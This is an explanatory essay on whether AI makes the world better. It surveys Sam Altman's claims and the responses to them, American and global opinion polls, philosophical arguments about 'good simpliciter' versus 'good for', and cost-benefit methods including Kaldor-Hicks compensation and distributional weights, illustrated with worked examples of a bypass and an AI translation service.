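# Does AI make the world better? Net social benefit, concrete effects and the ethics of the claim

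## What do people mean when they say AI makes the world better?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people normally need intelligence, such as translating a letter or writing software. Many people who build these systems say that AI makes the world better, or that its benefits outweigh its harms, while many others say the opposite. Philosophers and economists have long argued over similar claims about other things, because anyone who makes such a claim has to decide what counts as a benefit and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

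Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, put the favorable case bluntly in October 2026, when Politico's newsletter and podcast Decoded asked him how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from that of its rival Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026), he answered that OpenAI, unlike "some of the stricter AI safety people", thinks the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for the sake of people's agency. He tied this to the light regulation that OpenAI favors, under which some things will go wrong while society works out how to cope. He would refuse a trade in which OpenAI prevented all major hacks, scams and other misuse, because he believes people will do orders of magnitude more good than bad with AI. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times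 as much good as harm, though he probably meant it as emphasis.

Altman also set limits. He does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", among which he counts a serious loss of control to AI. And as Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. He said he understood the view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". So his position is more than a sum of good and bad: he also cares who gets to use the technology. (Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models.)

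Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, responded that Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud", which Marcus paraphrased as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Marcus was objecting to who bears the harm and who gets the benefit, and did not dispute the hundred-to-one claim here. Rob Thubron, a reporter at TechSpot, challenged that claim. Thubron listed job losses, pollution from data centers and copyright infringement among the harms, and wrote that the concrete benefits are harder to list and often small. Neither Altman nor Thubron offered measurements.

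### The claims in circulation

Altman claimed that AI does more good than bad. People who say that AI is good for the world often mean something rather different, so different evidence is relevant.

Some people who say AI makes the world better are describing their goal. The Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in 2017, include the principle that developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Whether developers sincerely share this goal or care only about money, what they build can help people or leave them worse off.

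Others make a forecast. On *The Tonight Show* in December 2025, Altman said that AI could eradicate illnesses, but also that people could misuse it in ways society is not remotely prepared for (Fortune, 2025). "Could" is much weaker than "will", and a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong. Forecasts of cures still strongly influence debate, partly because they support the argument that delaying AI leads to deaths.

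People also attach the label "AI for good" to particular projects and events. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, held its first AI for Good summit in 2017. The summit's aim, as quoted in *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018), was to make AI central to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as "no poverty" and "zero hunger". Berendt, a computer scientist, looked at how several such initiatives decide what qualifies. They mostly go by the field, such as health or education, and by the partner, typically a government or a nonprofit. One summer program asks for data projects "with social impact", but Berendt points out that national surveillance programs also have social impact.

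Berendt also observed that the people these projects are supposed to help generally don't pay for them, so there is no market price to indicate what the help is worth, and the term "social good" is used instead. A price would be an imperfect guide, but it would at least show that somebody wanted the help enough to pay for it. The label has attracted critics partly because it reflects only what the organizers intended.

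In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of American adults took the view that AI does more harm than good, the opposite of Altman's claim. This view needs the same support as his. Even a long list of harms cannot establish it without some estimate of the good.

Vagueness about the good in question goes back well before the current boom. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, most of them published after 2016. They found "beneficence", the ethicist's word for promoting good, in 41 of the 84, counting related terms such as well-being and the common good. Few of the documents defined it. Those that did mentioned things as far apart as economic prosperity, peace and happiness, and the augmentation of human senses. (Avoiding harm was more popular, with 60 documents.)

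The documents varied just as widely on who should benefit. Companies tended to name their customers. Other bodies named "everyone", "society", "as many people as possible", the planet or, in one case, "all sentient creatures", which would include many animals. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from any single African or South American country, so the people writing on behalf of humanity came from a fairly small and rich share of the world's population.

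One company document offered customer demand as proof that a system had done good, while a couple of others called for new measures of human well-being. An app that millions of people use every day but that leaves them miserable would count as good only by the first standard. Jobin and colleagues concluded more generally that the result of weighing risks against benefits depends on whose well-being one is trying to promote and who does the weighing.

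Berendt had made a related point about the wording of the principles. "All humanity" and "as many people as possible" are different groups, and nobody can tell how large the second one is without knowing what is possible. Even when the group is clear, such phrases don't specify how much each member should get. A technology that gave everyone on Earth a benefit worth one dollar and gave its owners a hundred billion dollars would benefit all humanity. Another of the Asilomar Principles is that people should share the prosperity from AI "broadly", which seems to rule this case out, but Berendt counts "broadly" as underspecified too. The principles also don't cover what to do when people's ideas of the good conflict. Berendt then checked 99 contributions to conferences on AI and data science for social good, and concluded that researchers in the field do not ask often enough who defines the problem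 or what side effects a solution might have.

### What the public thinks

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the research site Our World in Data, compares five large American surveys that asked, in different ways, whether AI makes the world better. It includes only surveys that recruit people at random, not the many online polls that anyone can join. All five found more negative views than positive ones.

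The size of the gap depends a lot on the question. Pew asks about feelings, and in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Gallup asks about harm and good, and again only 9% chose good. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Its favorable group is probably so much larger partly because of the answers offered, since Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years and 42% expected a negative one.

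In the Gallup survey, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Read strictly, this means that the harm and good cancel out. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, which means only that AI does some of each. It seems likely that many of Gallup's 52% also meant this and weren't comparing the amounts.

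The trends also differ somewhat. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has hardly changed since. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% in the last year.

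People outside the United States are more positive about AI. Gallup also polled 37 countries, and Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them. In 25 countries, a majority of the adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their own daily lives, but in only 18 did a majority expect it to be good for their country. So in at least seven countries, most of these adults expect AI to improve their own lives, but no majority expects it to benefit the country. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that worry is high in Western countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common and often felt by the same people.

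In August 2026, Altman attributed the mistrust to the industry's poor explanation of AI's benefits, though he also thought it healthy for a society to be somewhat skeptical of rapid change (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'*, 2026). Roser advises the industry to take people's concerns much more seriously. Gallup's data are slightly at odds with Altman's explanation, because the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, but opinion did not become more favorable. Still, people can know a technology well without having heard about its best uses. Polls also measure what people believe about AI's effects, and the majority could be wrong in either direction.

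### A total, or an account of effects

People who make these claims judge in two different ways, which the example of a road can illustrate. Suppose a town builds a bypass to take through traffic off its main street. Drivers save time worth $3 million a year, and people living on the main street get quiet and cleaner air worth $1 million. Shopkeepers who relied on passing trade lose $1.5 million, and households beside the new road suffer noise that costs them $0.5 million.

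The *gross* benefit is the total of all the gains, here $4 million. The *net* benefit is that total minus the losses, here $2 million. *Net social benefit* is the total of everyone's gains across society minus the total of everyone's losses.

That definition includes everyone's gains and losses. If drivers now buy their coffee at a service station on the bypass, and the station earns the $1.5 million that the shopkeepers lost, its gain counts too. Net social benefit then rises to $3.5 million, even though the shopkeepers are as badly off as before.

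The effect of the bypass is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it, rather than the difference between the town before and after. If online sellers were about to take $0.5 million of the shopkeepers' trade anyway, the bypass caused only $1 million of their $1.5 million loss.

The choice of counterfactual affects Altman's claim too. If the alternative is a world without AI, all the extra good that people do with AI counts in its favor. But the alternative he rejected was AI under much tighter control, and people would presumably keep some of the good in that case. The comparison is then between the harm and the good that the controls would prevent. The lost good might still be enormous, but nobody can work out its size from the overall ratio of good to bad.

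The other way of judging is to list concrete effects without adding them up. A *concrete effect* is a change, good or bad, that a particular AI system makes to the lives of identifiable people or groups. A similar list for the bypass would include commuters getting home ten minutes earlier, the bakery on the main street closing, and a family by the new road no longer being able to sleep with the window open. The list depends on the counterfactual as much as the total does, so the bakery's closure belongs on it only if the bakery would otherwise have stayed open. A councillor who reads the list still has to decide whether the commuters' ten minutes justify the family's bad nights. The total already includes that decision, because somebody had to put a dollar figure on a night's sleep to calculate it.

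AI also differs from a bypass in that it is not a single project, so asking whether it makes the world better is more like asking whether roads do. A total for AI would have to cover every system in use, including the ones that scammers run. An account of concrete effects can start with one system and the people it affects, though it might never cover them all.

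## Can the world be made better, or only better for someone?

A councillor has to know what "better" means whether she adds up the effects of a bypass or only lists them. The bypass is better for commuters because they get home sooner. It is harder to say what it would mean for the bypass to make the world better, since the world has no aims of its own for the bypass to serve. Since the 1950s, several philosophers have argued that "a better world" has no clear sense unless the speaker adds for whom, or in what way, it is better. Others have defended the phrase, and at least one has attacked "better for someone" instead.

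The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes the relevant uses of "good". "It is good for him to talk to her" means that talking to her benefits him. "It is good that you came" need not be about a benefit to anyone in particular. Philosophers call this goodness *simpliciter*, Latin for "simply". In "That is a good knife", "good" means good as a knife. Consequentialists, who hold that people ought to do whatever would have the best results, usually mean best simpliciter. Many people who say that AI makes the world better seem to mean better simpliciter too.

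### Big fleas and bad missiles

Geach begins *Good and Evil* (1956) by distinguishing *predicative* adjectives, such as "red", from *attributive* ones, such as "big". "This is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red", but "this is a big flea" does not split in the same way. If it did, a big flea would also be a big animal, because fleas are animals.

"Good" works like "big" in that its meaning depends on the noun it describes. If Jack is a good thief, it does not follow that Jack is good. Geach also imagined two people looking at a distant object. One sees that it is red, and the other, who is color-blind but has sharper eyes, sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by having one see that it is good and the other see that it is a car.

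Geach concluded that nothing is just good or bad. A thing can only be a good or bad so-and-so, and the noun provides the standard. This does not make "good" hopelessly ambiguous. Geach compared it to "the square of" in arithmetic, which has one meaning even though no single number can multiply every number to give its square. The square of any given number is still definite.

Some nouns, though, are too empty to provide a standard, such as Geach's examples "thing" and "event". Judged as something that befalls a living creature, Caesar's murder was bad. Judged as the fate of someone who hoped for worship as a god, it was good, and judged as his killers' act, it was one or the other. But Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*. He did not discuss "world", but that noun seems at least as empty as "event".

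Pigden replied in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990) that this shows only that "good" has an attributive use, which nobody had denied. His counterexample is a nuclear missile. A person may think an excellent missile is bad, even evil. She doesn't mean that it is a bad missile. She doesn't mean that it is a bad artifact either, because "artifact" is either as empty as "event" or sets a standard of efficiency, which the missile meets. So "bad" makes sense here without depending on a noun. A follower of Geach could answer that she means the missile is bad for the people it might kill. That may be what she means, but it would take an argument to show that she must mean it.

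Geach also argued from translation. The Greek word for "good" has much the same range of uses as the English one, which would be a strange coincidence if "good" were two unrelated words, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Pigden agreed that the uses need something in common, and he offered two definitions. A good X is or does, to a high degree, what Xs have to be or do, and a good thing, full stop, is or does, to a high degree, what *things* have to be or do. The definitions differ only in the noun, so there is no coincidence to explain.

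These replies succeed against Geach's original arguments. They are less helpful to anyone who wants to say that AI makes the world better, because Pigden is an *error theorist*. He thinks moral judgments make sense but are mostly false, since the properties they ascribe to things don't exist. On his view, the claim that AI makes the world morally better is meaningful but untrue, and so is the claim that AI makes it morally worse. He does accept more modest uses of "good", in which an actual person or group sets the requirements. For example, a counter-revolution can be a good thing from the financiers' point of view because it gives them what they want.

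### A repaired version of the argument

The word "famous" has two uses, a possibility missing from Geach's case. Someone can be a famous stamp collector, known to every other stamp collector, without being famous, whereas Muhammad Ali was simply famous. If "good" also has two uses, the example of the big flea proves nothing about its unqualified use.

Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, tried to show that "good" is not like "famous". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

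1. If there is a property of being simply good, people can think about it.
2. If they can think about it, they can express it in a sentence such as "pleasure is good".
3. If they can express it in that sentence, they can also express it with "good" in front of a noun, as in "pleasure is a good sensation". (Anyone who can say "this car is black" can also say "this is a black car".)
4. But "good" in front of a noun never expresses it.

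It follows that there is no such property. Almotahari and Hosein support the last premise with a test that "famous" passes and "good" fails. Tomás de Torquemada, who ran the Spanish Inquisition, was a famous torturer. Suppose that he also played chess. Then "Torquemada was a famous chess player, but of course he wasn't famous *as* a chess player" sounds odd but can be true. Now suppose that he was good at torturing people. "Torquemada was a good chess player, but of course he wasn't good *as* a chess player" is still a contradiction, and the people Almotahari and Hosein consulted heard it as one.

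The test also raises a problem for Pigden, who said that a person who thinks a missile is evil avoids calling it "a bad missile" because listeners would misunderstand. If misunderstanding were the only obstacle, she could add "though it isn't bad as a missile", but the result sounds contradictory too.

The third premise is probably the weakest. Some English adjectives have a meaning after a verb that they cannot have before a noun. "Maria is certain" means that Maria is sure, but "a certain woman" cannot mean a woman who is sure. This doesn't show that there is no such thing as being sure. "Good" might work the same way. The comparison with "black" and "famous" makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

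The philosopher Richard Arneson suggested that defenders of plain goodness could give up on the English word and invent a new one, as physicists do whenever they need a term. Almotahari and Hosein answered that physicists had to name the Higgs boson because nobody could have noticed it in ordinary life. Defenders of plain goodness, however, believe that people notice it all the time and act on it, so it would be very strange if no language had a word for it.

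They also considered whether "world" might itself provide a standard, so that one world could be better than another *as a world*. They compare this to "famous object". A person can be more famous than someone else as a tennis player, but it is hard to understand what being more famous as an object would mean. Similarly, they can't see what would make one possible world better than another purely as a possible world. This objection does not depend on the third premise, and it seems right. Anyone who ranks worlds is using some further standard, such as how happy people are in them, and can be asked to name it.

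### Foot on good states of affairs

Philippa Foot shared Geach's suspicion of "good event", but she noticed that people sensibly call it a good thing that rescuers saved lives in a disaster. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), she asked how such remarks make sense. Most remarks that something is good are relative to somebody. Leopards' speed is good for leopards and bad for gazelles, and there seems to be nothing to add about whether it is good in itself. Foot thought remarks about the rescue are different because they express the outlook of a benevolent person, who wants other people to do well. For such a person, the state of affairs is better when more people escape the disaster.

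But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice, which has other aims, limits what a benevolent person may do. Someone who owes money should pay it back without having to work out first whether the world would be better if he kept it. Killing a hospital patient to make a serum that would save five others is unjust, so a benevolent person may not do it. Foot objected that utilitarians, who are consequentialists about well-being, take a phrase that belongs inside morality, where it describes what benevolent people aim at, and use it as an outside standard for judging the rest of morality. She later compared this to an architect mistaking a pillar that supports one interior arch for one that holds up the whole building.

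In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009) about how she had arrived at this view, Foot recalled that she could not make sense of ideas such as "the best state of affairs", but could make sense of virtues and vices. She was not a relativist. The news of the concentration camps, which reached her in Oxford in 1945, had convinced her that morality can't just express people's attitudes, because then nobody could tell a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" and mean anything substantial by it. So a person can doubt that one world is better than another, rather than only better for someone, and still believe firmly in right and wrong.

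On Foot's view, "this AI product makes the world better" means at most that a benevolent person would welcome its effects. If the company copied books without the writers' permission to build the product, a large benefit to readers would not settle whether it treated the writers justly.

Foot hoped her account would remove an old puzzle facing everyone who rejects consequentialism. Scheffler (1985), replying to her, restated it: how can it be rational to forbid a wrong act that would reduce the total number of equally wrong acts and make no other moral difference? Foot answered that the puzzle gets its force from the idea of a best state of affairs. But Scheffler's question is about the number of wrong acts, and it still seems puzzling even to someone who never uses the phrase "state of affairs". To answer him, Foot would have to say more about why justice forbids an unjust act even when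 it would prevent several others. Her point about what gives talk of good outcomes its meaning, however, doesn't depend on solving the puzzle.

The defenses of ordinary language don't help much against Foot either. Pigden can point to people who use "good" or "bad" without a noun, but Foot already agreed that some of these remarks make sense.

### Does plain goodness do any work?

Judith Jarvis Thomson took Geach's view further. She argued in *Normativity* (2008) that all goodness is goodness in some way. A toaster can be good as a toaster, an actor can be good as Hamlet, a textbook can be good for teaching logic, and some food is good for cats. People have at least a rough idea of how to check each of these, just as someone who understands tennis can work out what makes a good tennis player. But Thomson thought that nobody has any idea how to find out whether something is simply good.

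Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, replied that people disagree as much about what makes a good person or a good film as they do about plain goodness. If disagreement showed that people had no grasp of a standard, they would have no grasp of what a good person is, which Thomson would hardly accept. This answers her argument from standards, because the amount of disagreement does not distinguish plain goodness from the other kinds.

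Foot also worried that plain goodness would have to be built into the universe, with no connection to human interests. Cosker-Rowland replies that which things are good simpliciter is a separate question from what makes them so. Friendship, for example, might be good simpliciter because people would judge it to be good if they were fully rational. In that case, plain goodness would depend on people.

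There are also arguments for plain goodness. People disagree about whether democracy has any value beyond what it does for citizens, and about whether it is good to punish a murderer even if the punishment deters and reforms nobody. If plain goodness makes no sense, these people only seem to disagree. "It's good that the Nazis lost the war" seems to mean more than that their defeat was good for a lot of people. People who have never studied philosophy also say it was good that the United Kingdom pardoned the mathematician Alan Turing, although he had been dead for nearly sixty years and the pardon can hardly have done him much good.

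Foot could reply that a just person would welcome the pardon, and that no further kind of goodness is needed. Cosker-Rowland's examples do not prove that anything is good simpliciter, but they still put the burden of proof on the skeptics, which is most of what Cosker-Rowland wanted the examples to do.

Richard Kraut accepts that talk of plain goodness is meaningful, but in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) he argues that it is idle, like talk of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things. If smoking will cause a smoker pain, he has a reason to quit, because the pain is bad for him. If the pain is also bad apart from being bad for anyone, he seems to have a second reason, but that counts the same pain twice. Kraut infers that plain goodness and badness never give anyone a reason to do anything, and that the best explanation is that they don't exist.

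Cosker-Rowland has a better explanation, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose that one medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best. Nobody would say that a patient has three reasons to take it, because "the best" only sums up the other two. In the same way, the smoker's reasons to quit are the pain and the shorter life. "Bad simpliciter" adds nothing to them, but neither does "bad for him". So if Kraut's argument disposed of plain goodness, it would dispose of "good for" as well, and he wants to keep that. (Kraut also argues, case by case, that pleasure, beauty, biodiversity and other candidates are not good simpliciter. Cosker-Rowland leaves those arguments aside.)

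This reply preserves plain goodness but limits its use in arguments about technology. If an AI system spots a tumor early and the patient lives, the reason to use the system is that the patient lives. The fact that the world is also better gives nobody a further reason to use it.

Another part of Cosker-Rowland's account suggests why people add it. Calling something good, in any sense, implies that certain people have reason to respond to it favorably. If something is good for Ana, everyone who cares about her has such a reason, whereas if it is good simpliciter, everyone does. So a company that calls its product good for its customers gives a reason to people who care about those customers, while a company that says its product makes the world better implies that everyone ought to welcome it, including people who lose their jobs to it.

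### Doubts about "good for"

Skeptics such as Kraut want to replace the notion of what is simply good with that of what is good for people. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, thinks that "good for" is the unnecessary notion. He compares two arguments that people should promote pleasure. The first has three premises: people should promote what is simply good, only what is good for individuals is simply good, and only pleasure is good for individuals. The second has two: people should promote what is simply good, and only pleasure is simply good. Both reach the same conclusion on the same basis, so "good for" seems to add nothing.

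A natural objection is that "good for" explains why choosing between people is painful. If a doctor can relieve either Ana or Ben, something is lost whichever she chooses, seemingly because one good is *for* Ana and the other is *for* Ben. Hurka replies that Ana's relief and Ben's relief are two separate goods, and that the loss of one is enough to regret. Someone who takes $50 instead of $20 has no such loss to regret, because the larger sum includes everything in the smaller one.

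Hurka's argument is strong against people who think that "good for" names a special kind of value that nobody can explain in other terms. He concedes that his case would fail if the objections to plain goodness succeeded, because he would then have nothing to replace "good for" with. He also accepts purely descriptive uses of "good for". Changing the oil regularly is good for a car, for example, and someone who calls a tax cut good for rich people may mean only that it gave them money.

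A list of concrete effects needs only descriptive uses like these. "The translation app was good for Ana" can mean just that Ana could read her lease. Whether that was valuable, and how valuable, is a separate question, and her landlord might disagree with her about it while accepting that the app had this effect.

### A better world as a sum

Some philosophers have tried to define a better world in terms of what is good for someone. One proposal is that calling something simply "good" means it is good from the point of view of the universe, just as calling it "good for Jack" means it is good from Jack's point of view. But the universe, unlike Jack, doesn't seem to have a point of view.

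A more promising proposal is that the world gets better when the total of what is good for each person goes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the agglomerative theory and notes that John Rawls attributed it to utilitarians. Net social benefit is a version of this idea. The proposal gives "a better world" a meaning that Geach's grammar allows, because "better" is short for "better for people, in total". Almotahari and Hosein grant, for the sake of argument, that this makes sense even when some people gain and others lose.

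The theory still has to specify whose good counts toward the total. The encyclopedia points out that an outfit can be bad for someone's tan line, but nobody wants to count the interests of tan lines, or of cars. Corporations and animals are harder cases, and guidelines that promise benefits to "society" would presumably settle them differently from guidelines that promise benefits to "all sentient creatures". The theory also needs a method for adding up different people's gains and losses, and a reason to think that adding them is fair. It leaves out anything that is good without being good for anyone, so someone who believes that deserved punishment is good in itself will find the total incomplete.

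Even a correct total would not give as strong a reason to act as people expect from "a better world". It sounds bizarre to admit that an act would make the world better but deny that one needs a strong reason not to do it. Almotahari and Hosein argue that "better for people" does not create the same need. In their example, four people on a boat are dying of starvation and will survive only if a fifth gives up his life to feed them. Suppose that this would be better for the group overall. It is still not odd to say that he doesn't have to do it, or that he must not kill a sixth person to save the four, even though that would also be better for the group.

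The sum view therefore gives "a better world" a meaning, but it doesn't settle Foot's question of whether everything else in morality should be judged by whether it leads to a better outcome.

### Five gaps to fill

If the skeptics are right about plain goodness, "AI makes the world better" is incomplete in the way that "Maria is taller" is. Listeners can make sense of that sentence if they know whom Maria is taller than, and otherwise they ask. Geach accepted that "Seggie is good" is fine among people who know that Seggie is a man, and that in the right company it can mean that he is a good deer-stalker. Almotahari and Hosein mention a waiter who says that the ham sandwich is waiting for his check, and whose colleagues understand that he means a customer. They admit that they have no full account of how context completes "good", but context plainly completes many incomplete sentences.

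The claim that AI makes the world better is difficult because listeners make different assumptions about whom it is better for and over what period. An investor may think of productivity over twenty years, while a newly unemployed illustrator may think of this year's rent. One can accept the claim and the other reject it even if they agree on all the facts.

If the skeptics are wrong, the sentence may be complete, but the speaker still has to identify the good that AI brings about. Cosker-Rowland suggests that mathematical discoveries might be good even if they never help anybody, so someone could hold that a program that proves theorems makes the world better. That position is coherent as long as the speaker doesn't also use it to imply that anyone's life has improved.

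So whichever side is right, a person who wants others to be able to check the claim has five gaps to fill:

- Which systems? "AI" includes programs that look for tumors in scans and programs that imitate a relative's voice for a scam.
- Better for whom? The answer can be a person, an occupation, a country or everyone alive. If some members of the group lose, the speaker should admit it, or explain how the gains and losses add up.
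- Compared with what? The alternative might be no AI at all, an older tool, or the same system under stricter rules.
- Over what period? A tool that saves a student an hour tonight could leave her a worse writer in five years.
- By what standard of benefit? Income, health, pleasure and getting what one wants can all point in different directions.

The claim that AI does more harm than good leaves the same five things unspecified, and survey questions usually leave out several of them too. The Annenberg question about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years specifies the period and, roughly, the group, but leaves respondents to choose the systems, the alternative and the standard themselves.

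A real system can show how much depends on the answers. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use these shapes to understand what proteins do, and finding one by experiment can take months or years. In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes online for free. Here is one way to complete the sentence:

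*In the year after its release, the AlphaFold database made many structural biologists better off than they would have been without it, judged by how soon they had a usable model of the protein they were studying.*

This is very plausibly true, since for many proteins nobody had worked out the shape by experiment. ("Many" matters, because a researcher who had spent years on a single protein may not have been pleased.) Here is another:

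*In the year after its release, the AlphaFold database made people with malaria better off than they would have been without it, judged by how many of them recovered.*

This is false, because a new drug typically takes a decade or more to get from the first idea to the patient, and nobody could have turned a predicted shape into a malaria treatment within a year. The two sentences share the same system, alternative and period, and differ only in the group and the standard. If the period in the second sentence ran to 2041, the sentence would be a forecast, and it might well come true.

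## How is the net social benefit of a technology calculated?

Once a speaker has filled the five gaps, economists have a standard method for turning the claim into a number. They call it *cost-benefit analysis*, and governments use it to choose between roads, hospitals and regulations. British civil servants must follow the version that HM Treasury (2026), in *The Green Book*, lays down for significant public spending. Simplified, it has five steps:

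1. List everyone's gains and losses, including those of people who never use the product.
2. Fix the counterfactual, which the Treasury calls "business as usual".
3. Put a price on each gain and loss.
4. *Discount* later effects, so that a pound next year counts for less than a pound now.
5. Add up the gains and subtract the losses.

Net social benefit depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The UK Treasury counts those of UK residents. If British customers gain from an AI translation service and translators in Portugal lose their incomes, the British total excludes the Portuguese losses. Pure transfers of money between UK residents cancel out. If a court fined a British AI company £1 billion, the total would not change, because the government would gain what the company lost.

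Analysts usually value a gain at the most a person would pay to get it, her *willingness to pay*, and a loss at the least she would take as compensation, her *willingness to accept*. The two amounts can be far apart. Someone with $500 in the bank cannot pay $5,000 to keep her street quiet, but she might well refuse $5,000 to let it become noisy. The calculated net benefit therefore depends partly on whether the analyst regards the quiet as already hers.

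Analysts start from market prices where a market exists. For things that nobody sells, they infer the value from what people do, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses near a park and far from one. They can also ask people how much they value something, but the Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and allows this method only where there is no robust evidence from behavior. Another approach uses data on life satisfaction. Unemployed people are less satisfied than people in work, even after allowing for their lower incomes, so counting only the lost salary understates the harm of losing a job.

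As of February 2026, the Treasury discounts most effects at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and at slightly lower rates after that. A benefit of £1,000 in five years' time therefore counts as £842. The Treasury does this partly because people prefer to have good things sooner, and partly because people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. It discounts effects on life and health at only 1.5%, because greater wealth doesn't make an extra year of life matter less.

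The method also ignores *sunk costs*, which are costs that nobody can now avoid. What a company has already spent on training a model is irrelevant to whether it should release the model, but it does matter to the claim that the model made the world better, because the company could have spent the money on something else.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

A change is a *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few people object to such changes, but they are rare. The bypass does not qualify, because it leaves the shopkeepers worse off. It is hard to think of a widely used AI system that would qualify.

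To approve anything else, economists seemed to need a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. In the 1930s, the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that science provides none. He retold a story about an official in India who tried to explain to a Brahmin the utilitarian idea that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but he did not see how anyone could prove him wrong scientifically.

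Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way around the problem in 1939. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they don't actually pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs in the 1840s, which was expected to make bread cheaper but reduce landlords' incomes. The repeal passes if the government could have used taxes to cover the landlords' losses and still left everybody else better off. Kaldor thought whether to pay the landlords was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

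Suppose an AI translation service is worth $50 a year more than its price to each of 1,000,000 customers, for a total gain of $50 million a year. Because of the service, 1,000 translators lose $30 million a year, or $30,000 each, after allowing for what they earn in other jobs. If the company that runs the service breaks even and the service affects nobody else, the net benefit is $20 million a year.

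The service passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If each customer paid $40 a year into a fund, the fund could pay each translator $40,000. Every customer would then be $10 better off than without the service, and every translator would be $10,000 better off, so the service and the fund together would be a Pareto improvement. But the test does not require anyone to set up the fund, so the service passes even if the translators receive nothing.

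Hicks later suggested that if a society adopts every change that passes the test, different people will lose each time, and almost everyone will probably come out ahead in the long run. This is plausible when the losses are small and fall roughly at random, but much less plausible for a translator who loses most of her income at 55. To make up for losing $30,000 a year, she would need 600 services that were each worth $50 a year to her, as this one is to a customer.

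Economists also often argue that governments should approve whatever produces the largest net benefit and then help the losers through taxes and benefits. That is sensible if the help arrives. Anyone who defends an AI product this way should therefore be able to say who will compensate the people it displaces, and by roughly how much.

### Weighting dollars by income

The Kaldor-Hicks test avoids comparisons between people as long as economists conclude from it only that the customers could compensate the translators. To conclude from a surplus of $20 million that people are better off in total, an economist has to assume that a dollar is worth as much to a translator as to a customer, which is the kind of comparison that Robbins thought unscientific.

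The economist John Harsanyi defended such comparisons in 1955. He pointed out that people make them all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. People can get them wrong, but Harsanyi thought evidence bears on the answer. If two people behave alike in every relevant observable way, there is no good reason to suppose that one secretly feels ten times as much. This seems a good reply to the Brahmin, although it settles less when people behave differently.

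Income is an observable difference between people, and it distorts willingness to pay. A rich man might pay $500 to avoid an hour's wait, while a poor woman might pay only $10, even if she hates waiting more than he does. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis values his hour at 50 times hers.

*Distributional weights* are meant to correct for this by making a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. The standard formula is

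w = (reference income / person's income)^η

where η, the Greek letter eta, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At η = 1, a dollar counts twice as much for a person with half the income, which means that a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody.

Suppose the customers of the translation service have the reference income of $80,000, and the translators' incomes fall from $55,000 to $25,000, with a midpoint of $40,000. The customers' weight is 1 whatever η is, so their gain remains $50 million. The translators' weight, calculated at the midpoint, is 2^η.

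| η | Translators' weight | Weighted loss | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $30.0m | +$20.0m |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | $42.4m | +$7.6m |
| 0.74 | 1.67 | about $50m | about zero |
| 1 | 2.00 | $60.0m | −$10.0m |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | $73.9m | −$23.9m |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | $79.2m | −$29.2m |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | $84.9m | −$34.9m |

At η = 1, the translators' loss counts double and the service makes people worse off overall. The net benefit turns negative when η rises above about 0.74, where the translators' weight is 50/30.

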